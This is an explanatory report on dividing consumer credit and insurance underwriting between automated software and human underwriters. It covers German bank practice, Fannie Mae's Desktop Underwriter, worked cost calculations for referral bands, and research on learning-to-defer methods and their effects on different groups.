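# Automated decisions and human underwriters in consumer credit and insurance: dividing the work, checking it and answering for errors

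## How applications are divided between software and underwriters

Underwriting is deciding whether to lend to or insure an applicant, and on what terms. Lenders worry mainly that the borrower will not repay, and they set the amount, the interest rate, the length of the loan and any security, such as the house bought with a mortgage. In personal insurance (life, health, home and motor policies), insurers worry about the size and likelihood of future claims, and they set the premium, the payout limit and any exclusions. For most of the twentieth century people did this work by reading files. Banks and insurers now let software decide many applications and pass the rest to human underwriters.

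In consumer credit, the software works largely from records of past borrowing. Credit bureaus are companies that collect those records and sell reports and scores to lenders. The three large bureaus in the United States are Equifax, TransUnion and Experian, and the best known in Germany is SCHUFA. A score is a number that ranks applicants by risk, usually with higher numbers for safer borrowers. The score only ranks applicants until someone matches it to a probability of default, which is the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay as agreed. If a lender estimates that probability at 3 percent for each of a hundred applicants, it expects about three of them to default but does not know which three. Insurers make similar estimates about deaths, accidents and burst pipes.

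A cut-off is the score or estimated risk at which the software's treatment of an application changes. Suppose a lender's software approves every applicant whose probability of default is below 2 percent, refuses every applicant above 8 percent, and sends everyone in between to an underwriter. This sorting is called triage. A straight-through decision is an approval or refusal that the software makes without human review, and a referral is the sending of an application to an underwriter. If the underwriter then decides against the software's recommendation, whether to approve or refuse, that is an override.

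The cut-offs should depend on what mistakes cost and how many files the underwriters can read. Lenders and insurers also set fixed rules that apply whatever the software's estimate. For example, a life insurer may use accelerated underwriting, which waives medical tests for applicants its software classifies as suitable, but still send anyone who declares a heart condition to an underwriter.

Software is cheap and consistent when the data clearly favor approval or refusal. A person costs more but can use soft information, meaning relevant facts about an applicant that the software's data fields do not capture. This is a sensible reason to send the middle group to underwriters, but it depends on soft information mattering most where the software is undecided. German bankers have described cases where this was not so.

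### A consumer loan in a German bank

Banks publish little about how they make individual lending decisions, so Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, reconstructed the process by asking people who know it. They studied German consumer loans of up to about one million euros; banks involve more people in decisions on larger loans. After desk research, they held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research, consumer advocacy and non-profit groups, then conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT; the others came from debt and credit counselling, law, financial research, SCHUFA and BaFin, the German financial supervisor. The paper maps who does what and lists what influences the people involved, based on practitioners' descriptions of their own work. The team did not track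 which loans were repaid or measure how many applications took each path.

Customers apply online or at a branch, where a front-desk adviser helps them enter their financial details. This help matters because the interviewees often named customers' input errors as an obstacle to a successful application. The bank then produces an internal rating from data it already holds on income, expenses and account history. It also obtains a credit bureau score, usually from SCHUFA, that reflects factors such as missed payments and the number of credit cards and current loans. The bank's software combines the two and displays the result as a traffic light.

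Green means the front desk should generally approve the loan, red means it should reject it, and yellow means the software has no clear recommendation. When the result is yellow, the adviser contacts a risk analyst, who reviews the application individually, considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software. Bankers call this the four-eyes principle because a second person looks at the application.

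Who decides when the light is green or red is less clear than the diagram suggests. A credit risk manager told Züger and colleagues that the rating is only one factor and that people make the decisions. For example, an analyst might approve a loan despite a poor rating because the analyst has reasons that put the rating in perspective. But HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a plain-language summary from the same research institute, says that front-desk staff have no authority to decide when the data are clear, apart from exceptional cases. The two accounts are consistent if the manager was thinking of analysts. For a customer with a clear green or red light, then, the software has in effect decided, even though a person is present. This matters legally in the European Union, whose Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment that a decision can count as solely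 automated even when a person is involved.

The software in these banks ran on if-then rules that management had set, such as "if the applicant has no current income, recommend refusal", and did not use machine learning. A machine-learning model would instead estimate from thousands of past loans how each fact about a borrower relates to default. Anyone with access can read the rules, but they fit only the situations their writers foresaw. In December 2025 HIIG still described rule-based systems as the predominant practice in this field. Staff who used the traffic light every day told the researchers that it was AI, while managers explained that it was not. Züger and colleagues regard this misunderstanding as a hazard in itself, since an adviser who overestimates the system may trust it where an informed colleague would object.

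One adviser described a case that shows the limits of such rules. A man close to retirement had accepted a severance payment that was easily enough to live on until his pension started ten months later. The adviser said that the case fitted no existing rating system. The software would register no current income and always recommend refusal, but an employee could overrule it.

This is a red case. A traffic-light system refers yellow cases, where the evidence is mixed, but here the data fields gave a clear result and left out the fact that mattered. The software had no reason to refer the application, so a person had to notice the problem. The same thing happened with a couple on parental leave who wanted a home loan. An employee told the banker handling it that the situation was understandable and that they should process everything by hand. In both cases, the intervention began with a member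 of staff who knew the customer's circumstances. An applicant on a website may have nobody to tell, and another banking expert complained to the researchers that online forms have no free-text field for explaining an unusual situation.

Züger and colleagues describe the people in this process by starting from a list of nine roles that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and two co-authors drew up for humans in automated systems. Front-desk advisers have an interface role, because they help customers use the system, and a corrective one, because they catch errors. Risk analysts have a resilience role, which for Crootof means stepping in when a system breaks down. The Berlin team widens it to include cases that a working system hands over because it cannot settle them. They also add a role called special case handling, which means recognising that the software cannot represent an application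 and dealing with it another way. A bank cannot program special case handling the way it programs a yellow light, because it depends on employees who have the time and the mandate to depart from the standard process.

The study then lists what shapes these employees' judgement. Some influences come from outside the bank or from its management, such as discrimination law or a shortage of skilled staff. Seven others concern the employees themselves. One is incentives, since an analyst whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts will probably be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on loan volume. Another is fear, because employees who face serious consequences for a single wrong decision may hesitate to depart from the software's recommendation when following it is safer. The other five are contact with the customer, freedom to reassess a file from the beginning, understanding of the scoring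 system, experience, and how employees see their profession. Interviewees were divided on the last of these, with most putting human expertise first and some considering the software more objective.

Another seven are technical, including data quality, screen design, the system's complexity, and whether anyone records the software's mistakes and corrects the rules.

Interviewees praised experience, and one said that a person with ten years in the job knows very quickly where to look. But personal judgment can bring in prejudice as well as soft information. A business adviser described colleagues who turned down a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry, and a financial researcher had heard of a lender that will reject a consumer loan when an employee has a bad feeling about it, even though everything on paper looks good. We can learn from an interview study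 that such things happen, but not how often, or whether the rescues outnumber the unfair refusals.

### A mortgage in the United States

American mortgage lenders divide the work differently, mainly because they often sell the loans they make. Fannie Mae, which the US government placed in conservatorship in 2008, buys mortgages from lenders and bundles them into securities whose payments it guarantees. This gives it a strong interest in how lenders choose borrowers, so since 1995 it has supplied them with underwriting software called Desktop Underwriter (DU).

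The lender enters the application data, obtains a credit report and submits both to Fannie Mae's underwriting software, DU. According to Fannie Mae's *General Information on DU* (2021), the software estimates the risk that the borrower will fall behind by weighing equity, credit history, savings and income together, so strength in one can offset weakness in another. It also checks whether the loan meets Fannie Mae's conditions for purchase. The lender then receives one of four results.

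| Result | Meaning | Does Fannie Mae waive its underwriting warranties? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve/Eligible | Credit risk and loan terms both acceptable | Yes, on conditions |
| Approve/Ineligible | Credit risk acceptable, but the loan fails a purchase condition | No |
| Refer with Caution | Credit risk too high for a DU loan | No |
| Out of Scope | DU cannot assess this kind of loan | No |

The last column shows why the recommendation matters to a lender. A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae normally gives representations and warranties, which are contractual promises that the loan meets the rules. If a promise is false, Fannie Mae can make the lender buy the loan back. Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2026) releases a lender with an Approve/Eligible result from promising that the borrower was creditworthy or that the loan was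 eligible. The waiver applies only if the data are complete, accurate and free of fraud, the lender meets every condition that the software attached, and the final terms match what the lender submitted. It does not cover the property's condition or value.

The lender still decides whether to approve or decline the loan, and Fannie Mae requires "prudent underwriting judgment" even when DU has approved it. The underwriter has to compare the credit report with the information DU picked up, look for contrary information elsewhere in the file and act on it. If the report lists a foreclosure that DU missed, for instance, the lender must work out whether the loan still complies. On paper, then, the underwriter has a good deal to do after an approval, though most of it is checking inputs rather than reassessing the borrower.

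The waiver also discourages lenders from disagreeing with the recommendation. According to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, its rulebook for lenders, the waiver lapses if the lender has grounds to set aside the recommendation and reach a different decision. Similar terms apply to approved tools that calculate the income of self-employed borrowers. Fannie Mae will not hold the lender responsible for the calculation as long as nobody has manually overridden the result.

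A "Refer with Caution" result works more like a red light than a yellow one. A German risk analyst can approve a yellow case on the analyst's own judgement. An American underwriter may approve a Refer with Caution case, but if the data were accurate, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* (2019) does not allow the lender to deliver the loan as a DU loan. If serious errors in the credit report caused the result, the lender may underwrite the loan by hand, where the product allows it, and sell it without the waiver.

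Fannie Mae's recent changes also show that a cut-off is a management decision and can change from one day to the next. Until November 2025, a borrower generally needed a bureau score of at least 620. Fannie Mae then replaced that minimum with a threshold in DU's own risk model, according to its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, and expected a negligible effect on the number of approvals. Seven months later it changed the minimum risk standard again for files created from June 27, 2026 onward, and its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update* (2026) forecast a "moderate reduction" in Approve/Eligible results. Two identical borrowers could therefore have received different answers if their lenders created their files a day apart.

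DU has included Fannie Mae's own credit risk model, built from the performance of the company's loans, since 2000, according to Fannie Mae's *There’s More to Mortgages than Credit Scores* (2026). Fannie Mae added machine-learning models in January 2026, according to *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem*, a U.S. News story republished by WTOP. The story says earlier versions only tested whether an application met certain criteria, which understates what they did. The American system therefore differed from the German traffic light long before 2026, because Fannie Mae was already estimating risk from how borrowers had behaved, while German managers write down what they think a risky applicant looks like.

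### How many decisions software makes alone

Public figures mostly don't measure how applications are divided between software and underwriters. The most solid figure comes from Fannie Mae's *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Lenders used DU to evaluate the "substantial majority" of the single-family loans that Fannie Mae acquired in 2025, a year in which it acquired about 987,000 conventional ones. Most of the rest went through another automated system, such as the one supplied by its competitor Freddie Mac, so only a small share were underwritten purely by hand. Fannie Mae doesn't put a number on "substantial majority", and the phrase includes loans that a person also reviewed. Given the checks that Fannie Mae requires of underwriters, the share that went through software without a person must be a good deal smaller.

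Lenders' own statements about speed suggest a larger role for software. The online mortgage company Better told WTOP that its system has a median decision time of two minutes and 24 seconds and can answer in 45 seconds. A person couldn't read a mortgage file that quickly, so software presumably gives at least the fastest first answers alone. But these figures are the company's own, and an applicant can get a first answer well before the checks that precede a closed loan. In the same story, the head of mortgage banking at Univest, a regional bank, said that AI there summarises complicated tax returns and that a human obviously makes the decision.

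For Germany, Züger and colleagues describe the routes an application can take but not how many applications take each one. None of these sources has figures on straight-through decisions in personal insurance. Anyone judging a particular lender or insurer needs to know how many applications its software approved alone, refused alone and referred, and what the underwriters did with the referrals. A single "automation rate" can mislead, because a firm that automates only approvals and a firm that automates only refusals could report the same figure.

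### The mistakes that lenders do not see

Triage can produce two kinds of error. A wrongful approval means accepting an applicant who then defaults or, in insurance, placing one in too favourable a risk class. A wrongful refusal means rejecting someone who would have been a sound customer. Both are defined by the result, not the quality of the reasoning, so a lender that approves a hundred people who each have a 3 percent risk of default will have about three wrongful approvals even if every estimate was right.

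Wrongful approvals eventually appear in a lender's accounts, but this can take years. Fannie Mae notes that the risk of default on a mortgage typically does not peak until the third to fifth year. Wrongful refusals hardly appear at all, because a refused applicant receives no loan and so cannot show, by repaying it, that the lender was mistaken.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and sees 21 of those borrowers default, a default rate of 3 percent. Of the 300 people it refused, perhaps 240 would have repaid, or perhaps only 100. The lender's records would be identical in either case. Managers who see only those records can cut the default rate by refusing more people, but they can't see how many good customers they turn away by doing so.

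Quality control usually leaves out refused applicants too. Fannie Mae, for example, reviews random samples of performing loans shortly after it buys them. Its repurchase requests came to 0.45 percent of the $329.3 billion of loans that lenders delivered in the year to April 2025, which is useful evidence about approved loans that broke the rules.

The gap also affects models that estimate risk from a company's past loans, because those loans went only to applicants the company accepted. By value, borrowers with scores below 620 accounted for less than half a percent of the conventional single-family loans that Fannie Mae acquired in each year from 2023 to 2025, while those with scores of 740 or more accounted for 71 percent in 2025. Such a portfolio holds plenty of evidence about safe borrowers but very little about the kind of applicant the old minimum score excluded, and errors in estimating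 those applicants' risk would do the most to keep sound borrowers out.

Banks do get some evidence about how applicants they refuse would have repaid. A person refused by one bank may borrow from another, and the credit bureau will then record whether they repay. But that loan has different terms, often including a higher interest rate, which may itself cause a default. Human underwriters add a little more evidence when they approve applicants whom the software would have refused, because the bank can then see whether those borrowers repay. These are applicants the underwriters expected to repay, however, so the results are weak evidence about those they turned down. Insurers have a similar gap in their evidence when a healthy applicant gets too high a quote and buys a policy elsewhere.

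If the bank had refused the man with the severance payment, his pension would still have started ten months later, but nothing in the bank's files would have shown that the refusal was a mistake.

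## Choosing which applications a person should see

A lender that sends its middle group to underwriters has to choose two cut-offs, and the range between them is the referral band. To set them, the lender needs to know how much a good loan earns, how much a default and a review each cost, and how often its underwriters approve borrowers who default or reject borrowers who would have repaid.

### Where a review pays for itself

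Take an invented lender whose loans are all alike. Each earns 800 if the borrower repays and loses 5,000 if the borrower defaults, in whatever currency. Write *p* for an applicant's probability of default. If the software approves the application, the lender can expect to make

$$800(1-p) - 5{,}000p = 800 - 5{,}800p.$$

This falls to zero when *p* is 800/5,800, or 13.8 percent. A refusal neither earns nor loses money, so a lender without underwriters should approve everyone below this break-even probability and refuse everyone above it. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) give the general formula for the threshold as the cost of a wrongful refusal divided by the combined cost of a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval. This lender would lose money on average even by lending to people who are 80 percent likely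 to repay, because one default loses more than six good loans earn.

Now give the lender some underwriters. A review costs 40 in staff time. The underwriter refuses 30 percent of the applicants who would have defaulted and, by mistake, 5 percent of those who would have repaid. The lender therefore keeps 95 percent of the good loans and 70 percent of the bad ones, and a referred application is worth

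$$0.95 \times 800(1-p) - 0.70 \times 5{,}000p - 40 = 720 - 4{,}260p.$$

Referral is better than straight-through approval when 720 − 4,260*p* is greater than 800 − 5,800*p*, that is, when *p* is above 80/1,540, or 5.2 percent. It is better than straight-through refusal when 720 − 4,260*p* is greater than zero, that is, when *p* is below 720/4,260, or 16.9 percent. The lender should therefore refer every applicant whose *p* is between 5.2 and 16.9 percent.

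| Probability of default | Value if approved | Value if refused | Value if referred | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 684 | 0 | 635 | Approve |
| 10% | 220 | 0 | 294 | Refer |
| 15% | −70 | 0 | 81 | Refer |
| 20% | −360 | 0 | −132 | Refuse |

Below the break-even probability of 13.8 percent, the underwriter's task is to find the defaulters among applicants the software would have approved, and above it, to find the good borrowers among those it would have refused. A review gains the most at 13.8 percent, where it adds 132 per application, and the gain falls to zero at the edges of the band. The band extends much further below 13.8 percent than above it because this underwriter is lenient, letting through 70 percent of defaulters, and so is little use among applicants who default often.

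If the underwriter instead approves everything, a referred application turns out exactly as an approved one does, minus 40. Referral is then worse than approval at every level of risk, and above 13.8 percent it is also worse than refusal, so there is no band of risk in which referral is the best choice. An underwriter who always agrees with the software also costs 40 and changes nothing. Even one who refuses 30 percent of applicants at random adds no value. A review helps only if the underwriter refuses a larger share of the defaulters than of the good borrowers, and with these amounts the gap has to exceed 5.8 percentage points for review to be worthwhile at any level of risk. The invented underwriter has a gap of 25 points. Finding the gap for real underwriters requires field evidence.

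### Relaxing the assumptions

If more applications fall in the band than the underwriters can read, the lender should keep only those where a review gains the most. This narrows the band from both sides towards the break-even probability. If there is only time for reviews that gain at least 60, the band runs from 9.1 to 15.5 percent. The lender then automatically approves applicants between 5.2 and 9.1 percent and refuses those between 15.5 and 16.9 percent. The band would be the same if a review cost 100 instead of 40.

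The workload also varies from day to day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts with a queue in which waiting has a cost, so each new referral costs more when there is a backlog. If a backlog drives away enough customers to cost the invented lender 60 per referral, the best band for that day is again 9.1 to 15.5 percent. That makes economic sense, but if two applicants each have a 7 percent risk, the one who applies on a quiet day gets a human review and the one who applies on a busy day does not, which may be hard to explain to either of them.

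Tired underwriters may also decide less well. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as changing with the work a person has already done, and chooses referrals accordingly. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses the related staffing problem of finding out who is good at which cases while keeping each person's long-run workload within limits. A lender that assumes a fixed 30 percent catch rate accounts for neither fatigue nor this staffing problem.

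The calculation also needs a well-calibrated model, one in which about 10 percent of the applicants given a 10 percent risk of default do default. Suppose a recession has doubled every applicant's true risk and nobody has updated the model. It still ranks applicants correctly, but the cut-offs are now in the wrong places. An applicant with an estimated risk of 4 percent has a true risk of 8 percent, and the lender approves them without review, which costs it 43 compared with a referral. An applicant with an estimated risk of 12 percent has a true risk of 24 percent, and the lender refers them when it should refuse, losing 302 on average.

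If the lender knows that true risks are double the estimates, it can move the cut-offs to 2.6 and 8.5 percent on the model's scale, or correct the estimates. Singh and colleagues test two standard corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which both use cases with known outcomes to convert a model's raw output into better probabilities. Refused applicants have no known outcomes, so the lender has the least evidence about calibration at the upper end of the band, where the mistake in this example costs more.

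Finally, underwriters do better on some applications than on others. Suppose a lender's staff are good at reading the accounts of self-employed people and catch half of the would-be defaulters among them, but catch only a tenth among employees with short credit histories. They wrongly refuse 5 percent of good borrowers in both groups. At a risk of 10 percent, reviewing a self-employed applicant gains 174, while reviewing an employee loses 26. The best band for reviewing the self-employed runs from 3.1 to 22.1 percent, but review isn't worthwhile for these employees at any level of risk. Using a single score band for both groups therefore wastes some of the underwriters' time.

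These differences depend partly on what the underwriter can find out that the software does not already use. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who see an AI system's recommendation before they decide. They may double-count evidence that the system has also used, as when an underwriter sees a low score and then marks the applicant down again for the missed payments that produced it. In the model, advice from a weak system can make decisions worse when a moderate amount of the evidence is shared. When nearly all of it is shared, it is always better to let the person or the software decide alone. The paper has no data from lenders, but its argument is a reason for lenders to ask what their underwriters can see or ask about that the software can't.

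### Other grounds for referral

Many researchers propose referring the cases about which the model is most uncertain. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is zero when *p* is 0 or 100 percent and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50 percent. This makes it a poor guide for the invented lender, which should clearly refuse an applicant with a 50 percent risk of default. If the lender sets the entropy threshold low enough to refer people with a 5.2 percent risk, it will also refer everyone with a risk up to 94.8 percent. When the two errors differ in cost, the lender should choose whom to refer by how close their risk is to the break-even probability, not to 50 percent.

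Uncertainty can also mean that the model has little evidence. Two applicants may both have an estimated default risk of 10 percent, one because thousands of similar borrowers defaulted at that rate and the other because the data include hardly any similar borrowers, so the model used an average. Approving either applicant has the same expected profit, since that depends only on the average risk. Thin evidence is therefore a reason for referral only if the underwriter can add to it, for example by asking for a year of rent records.

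Singh and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that can identify both ambiguous and unusual cases. It checks the model against past cases with known outcomes, then lists the outcomes it cannot rule out for each new case at a chosen error rate. For a loan, the list may contain "repays", "defaults", both or neither. If the list has one entry, the software decides the application. It refers the application to an underwriter if the list contains both outcomes, because the case is ambiguous, or neither, because the case is unlike those in the records.

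They tested this on 15 public datasets, including one of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, 22 percent of whom defaulted. With a single error allowance of 10 percent across all customers, the errors fell mostly on defaulters, the rarer group, and the list of possible outcomes included the true one for only 58 percent of them. Setting separate allowances for defaulters and good customers raised this to 90 percent. With a wrongful approval costing 10, a wrongful refusal 1 and a review 0.5, referral then cut expected losses by 13.6 percent compared with a single break-even cut-off.

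That calculation assumed a reviewer who was always right. Singh and colleagues found that the savings across their datasets lasted only while reviewers made errors in fewer than 18 percent of cases. That limit depends on their costs and referral rule, since the hypothetical underwriter above misses 70 percent of defaulters and is still worth employing inside the band. The average saving is also unclear, because the paper gives two costs for the single cut-off, 0.510 and 0.340. Singh and colleagues report an average saving of 38.6 percent, but against the lower figure it is about 8 percent.

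Missing or conflicting data are a separate reason for referral. If a payslip shows a monthly income of 3,000 and the bank statements show 2,000, the model may still produce a confident estimate from whichever figure someone typed in. *FinAbstain* (2026), a system for financial forecasting, requires a person to review the case when the sources contradict each other strongly enough, even if overall uncertainty is low. This rule detects only conflicts in the data the software has. It would not have flagged the German applicant with the severance payment, whose fields were consistent but left out the fact that mattered.

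Loan size matters because profits and losses grow with the loan, while reading the file costs about the same. For a loan ten times as large, the invented lender's band widens to between 2.9 and 17.7 percent. For a loan a fifth as large, the band disappears, and the software should decide every case alone. German banks therefore have a sound economic reason to involve more people in larger loans. But if cost is the only consideration, people who borrow small sums, who may have the least money, are also the least likely to have a person consider their circumstances.

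Fixed rules send some applications to underwriters, for example when a life insurance applicant declares a heart condition or a lender suspects fraud. These referrals leave less time for borderline applications. If underwriters can read 100 files a day and rules send them 70, the other 30 places should go to the applications nearest the break-even probability. Occasional checks on the outcomes of each rule's referrals are worthwhile, because if underwriters approve nearly all of them, that time may be better spent on other applications.

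### Training a model to choose who decides

All these rules use something about the application to guess whether a person would help. Learning-to-defer methods try to predict this directly. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) distinguishes them from selective prediction, in which a model abstains when its confidence is low.

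The idea owes much to Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), who treated triage in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* as a way to divide limited human effort. They gave each case a triage score, the expected human error minus the expected model error, and left the cases with the highest scores to the model. They tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for diabetic damage. Doctors were wrong on about 5.5 percent of images and the model on about 4 percent. The best division of the images between them lowered the error to about 3.5 percent, although comparing only the two overall error rates would have favoured full automation.

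Results improved for two reasons. Doctors were more reliable than the model on about 5 percent of the images, even though the model was better on average, and every image the model handled alone freed a doctor to give a second opinion on a harder one. Referring images based only on the model's uncertainty also beat both full automation and doctors working without the model, but predicting the doctors' errors as well worked better. Raghu and colleagues could measure this because a panel of doctors had discussed each test image and agreed on a diagnosis, whereas no panel can determine whether a loan applicant will default.

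Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a single model both to make predictions and to decide when to hand over. With their optional cost per review, and a limit on the number of reviews, the aim is

$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-g(X))\,\ell(f(X),Y) + g(X)\,\big(\ell(M,Y)+k\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[g(X)] \le b.$$

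Here *X* is the information the software has about an applicant, and *Y* is whether the applicant would repay. The software's decision is *f*(*X*), and the underwriter's is *M*. The referral rule *g*(*X*) equals 1 if the application goes to the underwriter and 0 otherwise. The cost of a mistake is given by *ℓ*, *k* is the cost of a review, and *b* is the largest share of applications that the underwriters can read. 𝔼 means the average over all applicants. The aim is to choose *f* and *g* together so that the average cost of mistakes by the software and the underwriters, plus the cost of reviews, is as low as possible without exceeding the underwriters' capacity.

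The invented lender is a special case, in which approving a defaulter costs 5,000, refusing a good borrower costs 800 and a review costs 40. The best rule is even simpler if all mistakes cost the same, reviews are free and there is no limit on staff. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the software should then hand over an application whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess.

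A model with limited data can't learn everything, so training both parts together helps because it lets the model concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak. In one test on small images of animals and vehicles, with 2,000 training examples, joint training got 70 percent of the answers right. Training separate models of the task and the expert, then comparing their confidence, got 62 percent. Mozannar and Sontag also ran tests on tweets and chest X-rays. Most of their experts were simulations, such as a program that recognised some categories perfectly and guessed the rest.

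Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. A lender needs underwriters' decisions on many files to train such a model, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert decisions required. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows experts' accuracy and availability to change over time. In its hardest test, on Reuters news articles, an expert could go from perfect accuracy to random guessing.

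Lenders also lack outcomes for the applicants they refuse. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from the American online lender LendingClub, which for 2012 include 53,367 issued loans with a final outcome, 8,644 of them defaults, and 337,277 rejected applications with no outcome. The loan amounts in the two groups are not quite comparable either, because the amount on an issued loan may reflect a reduction by the credit department, whereas the amount on a rejected application is what the person asked for. A model trained only on the issued loans would learn when underwriters approve borrowers who default, but not when they reject borrowers who would have repaid.

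A lender can still find out whether referral helps near its cut-offs. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) uses regression discontinuity, a method borrowed from economics that compares cases just on either side of a threshold. The invented lender could use it to compare profits. Applicants just below 5.2 percent are approved straight through and those just above it go to an underwriter, but the two groups otherwise hardly differ. Once the loans have run their course, the lender knows the profit on each application, counting a refusal as zero. If average profit jumps at the cut-off, referral is helping there and the band should start lower. If it drops, the band should start higher.

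The lender can also use this comparison to work out the underwriter's error rates. Suppose that 52 of every 1,000 applicants just below the cut-off default. Just above it, 36 of every 1,000 are approved by the underwriter and then default. The underwriter has therefore refused about 30 percent of those who would have defaulted, and the lender can work out the share of wrongful refusals in the same way. This works only at the lower cut-off, because applicants beyond the upper one get no loans, so the lender cannot observe their default rate. It also assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off. If referred applicants tire of waiting and withdraw, the lender will mistake some withdrawals for refusals.

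Palomba and colleagues ran tests on simulated data, pictures, tweets and X-rays. When the model handled 80 percent of the chest X-rays, human readers were about 21 percentage points more accurate on the rest than the model would have been. With photographs of galaxies, the model was better than the people, and referring more than 30 percent of the photographs to them made the results worse. Palomba and colleagues also point out that the usual measure, the change in accuracy over all cases, understates the effect on the cases people see. If a tenth of cases are referred, an overall improvement of 2 percentage points means an improvement of 20 points on those cases.

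### Who ends up in the queue

A referral rule can send some groups of people to underwriters more often than others, even if it uses no information about group membership. Suppose two applicants both have a true risk of 4 percent. One has a long credit history, gets an estimate of 4 percent and is approved in seconds. The other has recently arrived in the country, and the model, which has little data on this applicant, gives an estimate of 8 percent. The second applicant is referred to an underwriter, waits for an answer and, if a good borrower, has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly refused, which the first applicant did not face.

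Whether the lender can correct this depends on why the estimate is high. If 8 percent of recent arrivals with short files do default, the model is right about the group, and the lender can only tell its members apart by getting more information about each person. If only 4 percent default, the model is badly calibrated for that group and the lender can fix it. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, stress that a model may be well calibrated for the whole population and still be wrong for a group within it, and that developers rarely check for this.

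They argue that uncertain predictions are concentrated among groups with little representation in the data, so a threshold that looks neutral results in different treatment for different groups. Their consumer credit case is hypothetical and they tested no dataset, but they cite earlier experiments in which letting a model abstain widened the gaps in accuracy between groups. They prefer to show the underwriter every prediction, with a warning flag on the uncertain ones, rather than withhold any. They acknowledge that it is unknown whether this leads to better decisions. Their legal argument, under British equality law, belongs in the discussion of testing decisions for discrimination.

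Referral can also help an applicant. The invented lender's applicants between 13.8 and 16.9 percent would otherwise be refused automatically, so an underwriter is their only chance of a loan. A lender that wants to know how its band affects a group should count referrals that replaced an approval separately from those that replaced a refusal. Two groups could have the same total number of referrals even if the band helped one and hurt the other.

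Some experiments have measured unequal effects directly, though not in lending. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often innocent tweets were flagged as offensive when they were in African-American English and when they were not. The gap between the two rates was 22.6 percentage points with a classifier alone and 3 points with a simulated expert alone. Combining the two by comparing their confidence widened the gap to 44.9 points, about twice the classifier's. On the chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that referral raised accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points. The gains for female patients were smaller and could have been chance, but this does not show that women did not benefit.

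*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) is closer to credit, but its underwriters were AI agents built on language models, playing roles such as credit analyst and borrower advocate. Across 24,000 simulated applications, the agents investigated minority applicants 0.01 to 3.18 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up. Approval gaps sometimes favoured minority applicants and sometimes disadvantaged them. A lender that checked only approvals could miss such a difference in scrutiny, although a difference of 0.01 percentage points is negligible.

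*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that small groups are a particular problem for any rule based on confidence, because a model has few examples of them. Instead of abstaining, its proposed method draws on the larger groups to which their members also belong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could also abuse such a rule, using uncertainty as a pretext to divert people it would rather not serve. A lender could, for example, quietly refer them to a team that takes six weeks to answer.

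The mix of cases in the queue may affect the underwriters too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, galaxies, tweets and everyday pictures. About 3 percent of the X-ray training images showed the condition the model was meant to detect. When a tenth of all images went to a person, the methods referred between 38 and 48 percent of the images showing the condition. When the researchers made one category of tweet scarce in the training data, its share of the referred tweets rose from about half to about 90 percent.

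Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 galaxy pictures each into smooth and not smooth. Some saw an even mix, and others saw a set in which nine out of ten pictures were of one kind. People were less accurate on whichever kind was more common. They classified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies correctly in the even mix, but only 62 percent when most of the pictures were smooth. The researchers suspect that participants who had given the same answer many times in a row began to doubt it and switched, as students do in a multiple-choice test when the answer seems to be "B" too often. Their follow-up analysis is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

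An underwriter's queue may be just as lopsided. In a band of default risk from 5.2 to 16.9 percent, roughly nine out of ten applicants would repay. If underwriters reacted as these participants did, they would turn down more good borrowers because they had approved so many in a row. The effect may be smaller or absent, since underwriters are trained and reading a loan file takes more thought than sorting a picture at a glance. But when a lender moves its cut-offs, it changes the mix of files its underwriters read, and the error rates it measured before may no longer apply.

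## Deciding when an underwriter may overrule the software

Once an application reaches an underwriter, the lender's override policy determines how much that person's judgement counts. The lender can let underwriters overrule only the software's refusals, or its approvals as well. It can let them decide freely or only adjust the amount or price within a range. It can also require them to write down a reason, get a senior colleague's signature, or keep their overrides below a set share of cases.

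Underwriters who are worse than the software on average can still improve its decisions, but only if they overrule it in the right cases. People in the relevant field studies had different roles and were paid in different ways, which explains much of the difference in the studies' results. None of the studies concerns insurance.

### Replacing the software or correcting it

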